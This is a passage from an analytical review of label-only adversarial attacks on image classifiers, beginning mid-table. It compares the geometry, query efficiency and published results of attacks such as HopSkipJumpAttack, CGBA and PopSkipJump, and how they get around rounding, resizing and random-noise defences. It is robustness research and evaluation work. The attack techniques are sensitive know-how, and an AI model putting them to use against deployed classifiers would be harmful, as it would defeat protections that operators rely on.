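| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA (subspace) | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT (subspace) | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
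| PARS-OPT (two surrogates) | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

GeoDA reached a smaller distance than HopSkipJumpAttack at every query budget on Inception-v4. On Swin, it was ahead at 2,000 queries and slightly behind at 4,000 (28.03 compared with 27.32), and by 10,000 its distance was nearly twice HopSkipJumpAttack's. With five times as many queries, GeoDA's distance fell by a factor of 2.1 on Inception-v4 and 1.9 on Swin, while HopSkipJumpAttack's fell by a factor of about four. GeoDA relies most on the boundary being flat, and its improvement was close to the factor of about 2.2 that a flat boundary would give.

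This looks very different from the 11-fold fall in the 2020 paper. The later paper reports means instead of medians and uses different networks and budgets, so the two don't contradict each other outright. Still, they show that one can generalise little from results on a single network.

The plane also predicts the wrong order at 2,000 queries. On Inception-v4, GeoDA's schedule should, by calculation, leave it 1.8 times as far away as an attack that combines all its batches, but GeoDA was less than half as far away as HopSkipJumpAttack.

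Sampling from a subspace reduced the distance more than most changes to the estimator did. On Inception-v4, QEBA's subspace probes reduced HopSkipJumpAttack's mean distance at 10,000 queries by a factor of 3.2. The full-space attacks in the table that don't use surrogates differ by a factor of 1.6 at most. Drawing ARS-OPT's random vectors from a 56×56 colour subspace reduced its distance by a factor of 2.4 on Inception-v4 and 1.8 on Swin.

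The same subspace made the attack worse when the attacker already had two good surrogates. PARS-OPT's distance on Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries rose from 9.91 to 20.52. Xu and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

Momentum by itself had mixed effects. ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4 from 4,000 queries onwards, but clearly better on Swin. In targeted attacks on Swin with 20,000 queries, it reached a distance of 6.96, compared with 19.95 for Sign-OPT and 12.75 for HopSkipJumpAttack. The convergence rate of 1/T² doesn't predict when momentum will help. The theorem assumes convexity, as discussed earlier, and covers only an idealised version of the algorithm.

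The pattern was clearer on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tested with a ViT-L/14 image network. After 10,000 untargeted queries, the mean distance was 35.71 for Sign-OPT, 24.02 for ARS-OPT and 8.38 for PARS-OPT with two surrogates. But at 2,000 queries, the older Prior-OPT with the same surrogates had a slightly smaller mean distance than PARS-OPT (18.09 versus 18.67).

### Winning with the starting point

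With very few queries, labels provide little information about the boundary's normal. On ImageNet, a normal estimated from ten probes has an alignment of only 0.0065 with the true one (by calculation). DPAttack (Liu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless fooled a ResNet-50 on 37% of images within ten queries, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. Most of this success comes from the attack's first direction.

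To find that direction, the attacker divides the image into small square blocks and splits each block into wave patterns. For each pattern, they measure how much its strength varies between blocks, then draw random noise with the same variances. Keeping only the sign of the noise at each pixel value gives a direction of +1s and −1s without any queries. On ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 along such directions and 0.341 along Gaussian noise.

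The second stage improves the signs by flipping them in groups. RayS and its successor ADBA flip blocks that they repeatedly halve, regardless of the starting pattern. DPAttack flips groups made of runs of equal signs in the starting direction, and keeps a change if it brings the boundary closer.

Liu and colleagues used 200 images per experiment. With 50 queries, the version that picks its block size during the attack succeeded on 55% of images, compared with 22.5% for ADBA and 16.5% for RayS. At 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5%, 93.5% and 89.5%, and at 5,000 all three reached 100%. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 1,000 queries, the same version succeeded on 48.5% of images and ADBA on 45%, a difference of about one standard error.

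They also swapped the two stages separately, which makes this one of the more informative comparisons. On a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's search from a Gaussian start succeeded on 52.5% of images. Changing only the start raised this to 77%, changing only the search to 70.5%, and changing both to 85.5%. The start made the larger difference there, though none of these changes tests whether the boundary is flat.

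According to one theorem, the starting direction agrees with the signs of the true gradient more often than chance if the image's frequency variances predict the network's sensitivity well enough. Liu and colleagues assume that the boundary is locally flat to conclude that it is also closer in that direction. Two more theorems support their search over repeated halving, assuming that neighbouring gradient signs form coherent blocks and that the starting direction is slightly better than random.

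The check on the last of these theorems is weak. The predicted number of queries depends on how many runs of the starting direction overlap each block of equal gradient signs, and Liu and colleagues measured about one run per block. But among the largest gradient components of convolutional networks, these blocks were only about one pixel long. A single pixel can lie in only one run, so the measured value would be close to one for any starting pattern, including pure noise.

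They also list a "local curvature" for each kind of start, averaging about 58,700 for Gaussian noise and 68,500 for their own, and treat higher values as better for optimisation. If these were boundary curvatures in the units used so far, the radius of curvature would be below 0.00002, far less than one grey level. The values more likely describe the curvature of the loss, so they don't show that the attack works better on a curved boundary.

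Two reported results for HopSkipJumpAttack are hard to reconcile. Rahmati and colleagues report a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so at least half the images were within 0.05. Liu and colleagues report that only 21% were. Differences in implementation, input scaling or network weights must account for this gap, which is larger than most of the differences between attacks that researchers set out to measure.

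### Distances in a latent space

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) changes the distance itself. An autoencoder compresses the image x₀ into a short vector z₀, and the attacker searches among nearby vectors z. The image sent to the classifier is

x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀),

where G turns vectors back into images. Adding only the difference between the two decoded images keeps most of the decoder's errors out of the result. The attacker estimates a normal in the latent space and moves along a semicircle there, as in CGBA, an attack designed for curved boundaries. The search minimises the distance between z and z₀, and the shortest latent move need not give the smallest change in pixels.

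The paper presents the method as expanding the search space from k latent dimensions to as many as 2k. Its theorem shows that if G is Lipschitz continuous, the differences between all pairs of decoded images form a set of at most 2k dimensions. This bound applies when both images in a pair can vary. During an attack on one image, z₀ stays fixed, so the available perturbations are the set of decoded images shifted by a constant, and this set has at most k dimensions. Any gain in efficiency must come from something else, such as a better match between the decoder's patterns and the network's normals.

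The main comparison measures visual similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, which compares network features and is 0 for identical images. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 using ImageNet images and 5,000 queries, the new attack had an SSIM of 0.996 and an LPIPS of 0.017, compared with 0.860 and 0.147 for HopSkipJumpAttack. According to the abstract, LPIPS is below 0.01 at this query budget, but the untargeted values in the table range from 0.010 to 0.019.

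These scores are higher for smooth perturbations, so they can't be converted into distances. The ranking of the older attacks also depends on the network. At 5,000 queries, CGBA had a higher SSIM than HopSkipJumpAttack on a vision transformer (0.981 versus 0.883) but a lower one on ResNet-50 (0.824 versus 0.860).

For targeted attacks, the paper claims perturbations six times smaller than those of earlier methods on ResNet-50. The construction of the starting image needs checking before anyone credits this to geometry. If the encoded starting image doesn't have the target label, the attack adjusts it with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. The description of that step doesn't specify which network supplies the loss. If it is the network under attack, the adjustment uses information that a label-only attacker doesn't have.

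## Curved boundaries: targeted attacks and methods that adapt

An untargeted attack can end anywhere outside the original class, while a targeted attack has to end inside one particular class. Several groups believe targeted attacks face a more curved boundary. There are good geometric reasons to expect this, but few measurements, and different groups have drawn opposite conclusions from attack results.

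### Why a target class may have a more curved boundary

If every boundary between two classes were a hyperplane, the image's own class and the target class would both be convex regions with flat faces. In an untargeted attack, the image is inside its own class's region, so the creases between faces fold towards it. In a targeted attack, the image is outside the target region, so the creases fold away from it. At the boundary point nearest the image, there is a limit to how sharply the boundary can curve towards the image, but not to how sharply it can curve away.

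In a targeted attack, the image is outside the target region, and the nearest boundary point can also lie on an edge, where the target class ties with two others. This can't happen from inside a convex region, because a ball around the image would cross one of the adjoining faces before reaching the edge. The boundary has no single normal at an edge, so the probes give a blend of the two faces' normals. If the faces meet at a right angle, only a quarter of the probes get the target label.

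In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a straight path reaches a chosen class. They moved images along directions whose components were all +1 or −1 and checked 200 points on each path. Directions taken from an image of an unrelated class reached a random target class in 21.5% of cases on CIFAR-10, 3.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on ImageNet. When the directions came from an image of the target class, the rates were 38.7%, 11.9% and 10.1%.

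The average number of wrong classes on a path is about two on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, calculated by multiplying each rate for unrelated images by the number of wrong classes. A targeted attacker will therefore often encounter classes other than the original and the target. Because ImageNet has 999 possible targets, the 0.5% rate doesn't show that target regions are unusually thin.

The effect of curvature also depends on the distance moved. A curvature that hardly affects a move of length 1 can ruin one of length 50. In the experiments described next, targeted attacks on ImageNet start at a distance of about 85 from the original image.

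### Searching along a semicircle

Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, designed an attack that makes progress even if the boundary is curved. One round works as follows:

1. Estimate the normal ŵ at the current boundary point by adding up labelled probes. Round t uses 30√t of them. On ImageNet they come from a low-frequency subspace with 9,408 dimensions.
2. Take the plane that contains the image, the boundary point and the direction ŵ. In it, draw a semicircle whose diameter runs from the image to the boundary point, on the side to which ŵ points.
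3. Query the point on the semicircle at 45 degrees from the current direction, as seen from the image. If the label is still wrong, try 67.5 degrees, then 78.75, and so on, until the label is correct. (In a targeted attack, "wrong" means the target label and "correct" means any other.)
4. Do a binary search over the angle between that point and the current boundary point. The result is the new boundary point.

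SurFree follows the same path but picks its plane at random. If the boundary is flat, the plane cuts it in a straight line. By Thales' theorem, as before, the semicircle meets this line again where the direction to the image is perpendicular to the line. The new point is therefore the boundary point in that plane nearest to the image, even if ŵ is a poor estimate.

On a curved boundary, the right angle no longer guarantees the nearest point, but the search still finds a boundary point. As long as ŵ points roughly the right way, the semicircle starts in the wrongly labelled region and ends at the image, which has the correct label, so the label must change somewhere in between. As with SurFree, a round can't increase the distance.

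A search straight along the normal, as in GeoDA, has no such guarantee. Reza and colleagues work through a parabola that bends away from the image, with its vertex at distance h. The attacker starts at distance 2.83h, where the line from the image only grazes the boundary, and knows the normal exactly. A search from the image along this normal ends at the mirror-image point, again at 2.83h, and the next round leads back. The semicircle reaches 1.12h in one round. (One printed equation has the wrong sign in front of h², but these figures are right.)

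The same comparison is possible for a spherical boundary near the nearest point. With exact normals, GeoDA's step multiplies the angle to the nearest direction by κr, where κ is the size of the curvature. If the boundary bends away from the image, the semicircle multiplies the angle by κr/(2 + κr) instead, which is below 1 however large κr is. If the boundary bends towards the image, the factor is κr/(2 − κr), also below 1 because κr can't exceed 1 there. (Both factors are calculations.)

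### Stopping before the far side

When κr is large, κr/(2 + κr) is close to 1. The target region is then narrow, and the semicircle crosses it and leaves on the far side, almost as far from the nearest point as before.

The variant CGBA-H stops searching the semicircle earlier. It queries the semicircle at half the angle between the current direction and ŵ, then at a quarter, and so on, until it finds a point inside the wrongly labelled region. It then does a binary search along the straight line from that point to the image. By calculation, with κr = 5 and an exact normal, CGBA reduces the excess distance by 49% per round and CGBA-H by 75%.

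This is only slightly less effective when the boundary is flat. In the earlier example, where the attacker is at 10r and estimates the normal from 1,000 ImageNet probes, the new distance would be 8.4r with CGBA and 8.5r with CGBA-H.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives median distances over 1,000 images or image pairs for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The AHA attack uses its past queries to choose new ones.

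| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| AHA | – | – | – | 56.55 | 23.04 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
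| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

CGBA and CGBA-H hardly differ in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, CGBA makes little progress at first, while CGBA-H starts slightly ahead of AHA and stays ahead. The pattern was the same on a vision transformer, where CGBA-H reached 4.83 after 20,000 queries in targeted attacks, compared with 5.48 for CGBA and 8.34 for HopSkipJumpAttack.

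Much of the lead over HopSkipJumpAttack probably comes from searching a subspace, since HopSkipJumpAttack searched the full space in this comparison. In a separate test on 100 images, CGBA's untargeted distance after 1,000 queries was 5.29 in its usual subspace and 10.49 in one with nine times as many dimensions.

On CIFAR-10, all the attacks searched the full space, and the gap was smaller. After 1,000 untargeted queries on an 18-layer ResNet, CGBA reached 0.409 and HopSkipJumpAttack reached 0.531. After 20,000 queries, they reached 0.135 and 0.140, respectively.

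CGBA also overtook CGBA-H in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 once the budget reached 7,500 queries on that network. Reza and colleagues explain that the boundary looks flatter from the image as the attacker gets closer. In this report's terms, the curvature may stay the same while its product with the current distance falls.

### Measured or inferred?

The direct evidence in *CGBA* is a set of slices through the boundary for five images and five image pairs. Each slice contains the image, the first boundary point and a normal estimated from 400 probes. The boundary looks almost straight in the untargeted slices, while the targeted ones show narrow, strongly curved regions. The slices come from the start of the attack, so they don't show the boundary near the point closest to the image.

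The rest of the evidence is inferred from which attack did better, and such inferences can support opposite conclusions. In *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that the half-ball version of their Tangent Attack did better in targeted attacks than the ellipsoid version, which was meant for curved boundaries. They concluded that target regions are narrower and more scattered, and that this makes the boundary locally smoother. Reza and colleagues also start from narrow target regions but conclude that the boundary is more curved.

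Comparing the two versions can't settle the question, because their mean distances on ImageNet differ by at most 2.5% at budgets of 1,000 queries or more, and the ellipsoid was only 1.1 times as long in one direction as in the other.

An attack's starting point can make a larger difference than that. In *BOSH* (2019), Sign-OPT runs from about 400 random starting points for one MNIST image ended at distances between 1.36 and 1.55, because they reached different local minima. Reza and colleagues shortened the starting distance of targeted attacks by more than 30 by trying 50 images of the target class instead of one, which took about 110 extra queries.

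### Estimating curvature from labels

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) adds a curvature estimate to each round of CGBA. After the semicircle search, the attacker knows two boundary points in the search plane, the old one and the new one. Many circles pass through both. Each circle has a point closest to the image, and these closest points form a curve from the new boundary point to the image. The attacker does a binary search along this curve to find where the label changes. This gives a third boundary point, which determines one circle.

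Put the image at the origin and the old boundary point at (1, 0). Let γ be the angle to the new boundary point and θ the angle to the third one. The centre of the circle is then at

x₀ = ½ tan γ/(tan γ − tan θ), y₀ = x₀ tan θ,

and the estimated curvature is one over the distance from the centre to (1, 0). If the boundary is straight, θ equals γ and the estimate is zero.

Since the old boundary point is at distance 1 in these coordinates, the estimate is the slice's curvature times the current distance. This product is useful to an attacker, but it can rise with distance even if the curvature doesn't. The method also detects only curvature away from the image. If the boundary bends towards the image, the search stops at the new boundary point and returns roughly zero.

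Sun reports averages of logarithms. These must be natural logarithms, because Sun discards all estimates above 1,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3, yet some averages exceed 3. The table shows some of these averages converted back from logarithms, for normally trained networks and 50 image pairs.

| Dataset and current distance | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
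| CIFAR-10, 3 to 4 | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, 0 to 10 | 9.3 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, 30 to 40 | 26 | 0.41 |

This is the best evidence so far that targeted attacks encounter more curved boundaries than untargeted ones. The comparison is at equal distances, so the longer distance that targeted attacks travel doesn't alone explain the gap. Part of the gap may arise because the method counts untargeted boundaries that bend towards the image as flat.

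Sun's attack, CDBA, uses the circles to choose its next point. It runs a rough semicircle search and then queries one point on the curve of closest points. If that point has the target label, the attack continues along the curve; otherwise, it finishes the semicircle search. A parameter α sets how far the path bends, and α = 0 gives the straight search of CGBA-H.

CDBA with α = 0.75 did only slightly better than CGBA-H. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet pairs, the mean distance after 1,000 queries was 62.8 for CDBA, 63.9 for CGBA-H and 89.1 for CGBA. With α = 1, CDBA's mean distance was 64.2, slightly worse than CGBA-H's. Sun doesn't report results beyond 1,000 queries.

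### One slice and the whole boundary

A boundary in d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point, but a slice gives only one number. That number usually isn't an ordinary average of them, because the search plane usually doesn't contain the boundary's normal. If the unit normal's projection onto the plane has length q, the slice's curvature is the boundary's curvature along the slice divided by q.

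Far from the nearest boundary point, q is small. In a targeted attack on ImageNet at distance 35, with the nearest boundary point at distance 4 and about 100 probes for the normal, q is about 0.12 if the boundary is nearly flat. The slice then looks eight times as curved as the boundary in that direction. Sun's estimate of 26 would correspond to a boundary curvature of about 0.09, or only about 0.35 when multiplied by the minimal distance (all by calculation). The attacker sees a sharply curved slice, but the same boundary could be flat enough near its closest point for GeoDA to converge.

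The slant also explains why Sun's estimates on CIFAR-10 fell by about a quarter when the initial number of probes rose from 10 to 40. More probes give a better normal, which increases q and so lowers the estimate even if the boundary is unchanged. With 30 initial probes, the estimated normal was still about 40 degrees from the normal within the plane. Sun also suggests that better normals point towards flatter regions.

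Corners cause a different problem. Where two flat pieces of the boundary meet, the fitted circle depends on the spacing between the boundary points, which is set by the attacker's step length. Halving that spacing doubles the curvature estimate.

For targeted attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network at distances between 1 and 2, the main results also give an average logarithm of −0.63, while an appendix gives 1.51 for what seem to be the same conditions. The appendix value corresponds to an estimate more than eight times as large, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

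So an attacker can use a slice to judge whether a shorter step is worth trying in that plane. The slice can't show that the whole boundary is curved or that it is flat, since a slice through a saddle can be straight.

### Adversarially trained networks

Sun also found lower estimates for robust networks than for normally trained ones. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 at distances of 30 to 40, the estimate was 26 for the standard ImageNet network and between 1.2 and 2.2 for three adversarially trained ones. Networks trained to cope with ordinary image corruption, such as blur, had estimates of 15 to 18.

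Sun concludes that the estimate tracks how robust a network is, but ranking networks by the estimate does not always match ranking them by robustness. Among three CIFAR-10 networks trained against Euclidean perturbations, the second most robust had lower estimates than the most robust at every distance.

Slant affects this comparison as well. At the same current distance, a robust network's nearest boundary point is relatively closer, so q is larger. If it were at 15 instead of 4 in the ImageNet example, the estimate would fall by a factor of 3.5 without any change in the boundary's curvature. That isn't enough to explain the whole difference. The direction of the difference also agrees with measurements by Paiton and colleagues, who had full access to the network and found flatter, more distant boundaries after adversarial training.

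Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, argue that this flatness helps attackers. On 300 ImageNet images, GeoDA and HopSkipJumpAttack found adversarial examples at similar distances from the originals when the target was a normally trained ResNet-50, but GeoDA's were much closer when it was adversarially trained. DeepFool, which repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation, needed a median of two iterations on the adversarially trained network and four on the normally trained one. One would expect both results from a flatter boundary.

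DeepFool's perturbations were 17 times as long on the adversarially trained network as on the normally trained one (3.618 compared with 0.209). For label-only attacks, the ratio was smaller and rose with the number of queries. Rahmati and colleagues take this to mean that adversarial training protects less well against attackers who know less about the network.

Two planes would produce the same pattern. If both attacks start at distance 50 and the planes are at DeepFool's two distances, the query law gives a ratio of 12 after 1,000 queries and 17 after 20,000. The ratio is lower at first because both attacks start at the same distance.

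The figure of 0.209 may also help explain why GeoDA's best result earlier appeared to be 41 times the minimal distance. That ratio used the DeepFool distance listed in the GeoDA paper, 0.026 on a ResNet-50, which is an eighth of 0.209. If 0.209 is in the same units as GeoDA's distances, the ratio is about five.

Ma and colleagues conclude the opposite, that overfitting makes the boundaries of these networks more curved. They use this to explain why their ellipsoid version did better than the half-ball against two kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. But the ellipsoid version also did better against two defences that only compress the image, so its advantage isn't specific to adversarial training. Reza and colleagues attribute CGBA's lead on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, tested on 200 images, to flatter boundaries. Both groups show these results only as plots.

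Attacks limited to a fixed distance succeed far less often against adversarially trained networks. Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.03. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 51.8% of images against a normally trained ResNet-50 and on 1.2% against an adversarially trained one. Their own attack, GuidedRay, tests many directions towards the target class before refining one, and its success rate fell from 81.0% to 5.7%.

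These low rates aren't evidence of high curvature, because every attack fails when the nearest point of the target class is more than 0.03 away, even if the boundary is flat. HopSkipJumpAttack's rate on the adversarially trained network was 0.9% after 500 queries and only 1.2% after 5,000. This is consistent with the target class being out of range for most images, though a stalled search would produce similar results. Distinguishing the two would require measuring each image's minimal distance to the target class, using an attack with access to the gradients.

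## Rounding, preprocessing and random answers

The calculations so far assume that labels follow a fairly smooth boundary at the scale of the probes, which isn't true of many systems. Image files store whole grey levels, software resizes images before the network receives them, some classifiers add noise to their inputs, and tree-based models change their outputs in steps. In all these cases, a label-only attack can end far from the original input even if there is a misclassified input close to it.

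### Rounding to whole grey levels

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. On a 224×224 colour image, a probe of length 0.1 typically changes each of the 150,528 values by about 0.07 of a level. If the boundary point consists of whole levels, rounding removes the probe completely, so every query returns the same label. A value would have to move by half a level to round to a different one, and the chance that any of them does is about four in a billion.

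A boundary point found by binary search usually has fractional values, some of them close to a rounding threshold. About 5% of the values then jump by a full level, and the probe that reaches the network has a length of 0.35 instead of 0.1. It only loosely resembles the probe the attacker drew, so the same alignment takes about 12 times as many queries. Shorter probes do far worse. At distance 10, the published rule for HopSkipJumpAttack gives probes that change only about five values after rounding. (These are calculations for a flat boundary.)

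Rounding makes the label constant within each cube one grey level wide. The boundary therefore consists of cube faces, and the normal of each face points along the axis of a single pixel value. Longer probes average over many cubes, and their labels follow the boundary the network would have without rounding.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the effect of 8-bit rounding on HopSkipJumpAttack, using a ResNet-18 and 1,000 ImageNet images with 5,000 queries each. Against the network alone, the attack reached a mean distance of 3.6. With rounding, it reached 29.1 at its default settings and 5.0 after tuning.

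The setting they tuned, which they call a step size, scales the probe radius and the binary-search tolerance in Foolbox, the attack library they used. With rounding to 4 bits, three successive tenfold increases in the step size reduced the distance from 29.8 to 22.7, 11.2 and 9.7. When the system only cropped the image, the same four step sizes gave distances between 4.2 and 6.0, and the largest step size gave the largest distance.

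An evaluator can detect the problem without any queries by rounding the probes and counting how many values still differ from those of the rounded boundary point. A distance that keeps falling as the probes get longer is also a warning sign.

### Resizing and compression

Suppose a system accepts images of 1,000×1,000 pixels and reduces them to 224×224. The network then receives 5% as many values. Small changes in the other 95% of input directions don't affect the label, so most of each probe drawn equally from all directions is wasted.

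Resizing doesn't make the boundary more curved. In the larger input space, the boundary is straight along every direction that resizing ignores, so the added principal curvatures are all zero. With nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, the mean curvature falls to about a twentieth. The attack still needs more queries because the input space has more dimensions.

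Under the query law for a plane, when the query budget is well below the dimension, the distance is proportional to the square root of the number of input values, and so to the side length of the image. Reducing images from 1,024 to 224 pixels should therefore increase the distance by a factor of 4.57. In the untargeted experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues, it rose by a factor of 4.6 for HopSkipJumpAttack (from 3.6 to 16.5), 4.6 for the Boundary Attack and 4.4 for Sign-OPT. For 512-pixel images, the predicted factor is 2.29, and all three attacks came within 5% of it.

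This agreement isn't evidence that the boundary is flat. The starting noise also covers more pixels, which increases the starting distance by the same factor, and the Boundary Attack fits the prediction without estimating a normal.

When Sitawarin and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack at the network's own input size and converted the result back to the large image, the distance was 3.7. So nearby adversarial examples still existed, but resizing had kept the attack from finding them. The abstract's claim that attacks become up to seven times less effective matches the result at default settings (28.5), but the factor is 4.6 after tuning.

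The comparison also depends on how distance is measured. Distances of 16.5 over 3.1 million values and 3.6 over 150,528 values both amount to a typical change of 2.4 grey levels per value, so by that measure the attack did equally well on the larger and smaller images.

Bilinear resizing, which averages four neighbouring pixels, makes the system somewhat more robust because the image must change more to produce the same change in the network's input. For a perturbation of equal strength everywhere, the calculated factor is 1.57. The attack at the network's input size reached a distance of 6.0 with bilinear resizing, 1.6 times the distance with nearest-neighbour resizing. The ordinary attack ended at 25.5, 7.1 times its distance on the bare network, but most of that apparent robustness came from the failure of the attack.

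*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) examined cropping, rounding to 3 bits and JPEG compression as defences. With JPEG compression at quality 60, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the ordinary HopSkipJumpAttack reached a distance of 9.2, while a version that took the compression into account reached 1.5. The distance for the network without compression was 3.6. Rounding inside the compressor can help an attacker, because a tiny change that pushes a value over a threshold becomes a full step. All these distances are upper bounds, so they don't prove that compression made the network less robust, but they show that 9.2 greatly overstated the compressed network's robustness.

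The results for learned image compressors are harder to interpret. Even untargeted attacks adapted to them ended at mean distances between 6.6 and 17.6, so the compressors may be robust or the attacks may still fail to measure their robustness correctly. One compressor also appears in two tables with different results, and the two adapted attacks rank in the opposite order in the second table.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* likewise found that most defences built into image scaling are ineffective against a label-only attack that accounts for the scaling. An evaluator can test whether scaling affects the measured distance by submitting images at different sizes. If the distance grows with the side length for the same network, the preprocessing is the likely cause.

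### Random answers

Some classifiers add fresh noise to each input as a defence. Let the noise have standard deviation ν per value, and the attacker's probes σ. On a flat boundary, the label then depends on the sum of two random components along the normal, and the attacker knows only one of them. The signal in the averaged probes shrinks by a factor of √(1 + ν²/σ²), while the random error stays the same. Reaching the same alignment therefore takes

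1 + ν²/σ²

times as many probes. This is twice as many when ν equals σ, and 101 times as many when ν is 10σ. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, also conclude that the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's determines how well such a defence works.

The attacker can respond with longer probes, up to a limit set by curvature. Take an ImageNet boundary with a mean curvature of 0.05 and noise of ν = 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels. Probes of length 0.1 would need about 1,500 times as many queries as on a plane without noise. At a length of 0.5, this falls to about 90 times, including the effect of curvature, and much longer probes do worse again. If the boundary were a plane, the attacker could lengthen the probes until the noise hardly mattered. (All of these figures are calculated.)

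Probes can apparently be much longer in practice. For *PopSkipJump*, their version of HopSkipJumpAttack for random answers, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried a wide range of radii on classifiers without noise and chose one of the largest that gave similar results. On CIFAR-10 this radius is about 0.55 times the current distance, or some 1,700 times the original radius (by calculation). This suggests that the mean curvature of the boundary on CIFAR-10 is small enough for random probes to work at nearly the scale of the remaining distance.

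Random label flips harm binary search more than they harm the estimate of the normal. If a two-class classifier flips 5% of its answers, estimating the normal takes 1.23 times as many probes. But a search of 15 steps, the length that HopSkipJumpAttack's tolerance implies for MNIST, has a 54% chance of at least one wrong answer, and an early one sends the search to the wrong part of the line. The risk is lower in an untargeted attack with ten classes, because any label except the original counts as a success, so a flip from one such label to another does no harm.

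The table gives median distances on MNIST, divided by √d, when the classifier randomly changes some of its labels.

| Changed labels | HopSkipJumpAttack | Majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Voting reduces a 5% error rate to 0.7%, and the chance of an error somewhere in the search to 10%. If the error rate before voting is 10%, the search still fails 35% of the time, which fits the poorer result in the last row. These rates are calculated for two labels. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues presented label-only attacks as more robust to simple defences than attacks that use gradients or scores. The results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that this robustness doesn't extend to random answers, which also broke the Boundary Attack.

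*PopSkipJump* replaces binary search with a statistical model. It assumes that the probability of the correct label along the line follows an S-shaped curve, and estimates the curve's centre, its steepness and the rate of random errors. The attacker sends each query where it should provide the most information about these three values. The search stops when ten more queries would save no more than ten probes later. The attacker then calculates how many probes are needed to match the alignment HopSkipJumpAttack would get without noise.

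Giving every query the same number of repeats took far more queries, in some cases several orders of magnitude more. Much of the difference came from HopSkipJumpAttack's very short probes. Repetition is also a poor way to estimate a normal. By calculation, new probes are always at least as useful as repeated ones for a fixed number of queries, because each new probe also averages out some of the random error in the other directions.

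Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested *PopSkipJump* against three randomised defences on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10: dropout, which switches off random units in the network; Gaussian noise on the input; and random cropping with resizing. After the same number of iterations, the attack reached nearly the same median distance as HopSkipJumpAttack on the network without the defence. They conclude that the defences add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. However, *PopSkipJump* needed more queries, up to about a million per image at high noise levels.

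*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reports instead that even small noise neutralises most query-based attacks, based on tests of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The two results are compatible if those attacks didn't adjust their probes and searches as *PopSkipJump* does. Noise can still be a useful defence against an attacker who can't make the extra queries.

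Byun and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed almost the same. This is plausible for small noise if the boundary is flat. By calculation, an image at distance 0.209, the median that DeepFool found on a normally trained ResNet-50, would keep its label in at least 99% of answers for ν up to 0.09. Images closer to the boundary would start to change label at lower noise levels. Qin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the network on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise without losing accuracy on clean ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared distances instead of accuracy under attack because ordinary accuracy differed between noise types in their experiments.

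To measure those distances, they used the classifier's true probabilities to find where the correct and wrong labels were equally likely. A deterministic classifier that always returns the noisy classifier's most frequent label has the same boundary. If the original boundary is a plane, Gaussian noise doesn't move it, even though the noise can multiply the number of queries by 101. On a curved boundary, noise can add real robustness. In the ImageNet example above, with the boundary bending away from the image, I calculate that noise would move the boundary outwards by about 0.4.

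Random answers are easy to recognise close to the boundary, because the model sometimes returns different labels for the same input. Far from the boundary, the label may never change, so testing only the original image can miss the noise.

### Tree ensembles, where the exact distance is known

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds the numbers from many trees and turns the total into a label. Each threshold applies to a single feature, so the thresholds divide the input space into boxes. The total is constant within each box, and the decision boundary consists of box faces. As with rounding, the normal of each face points along one feature's axis.

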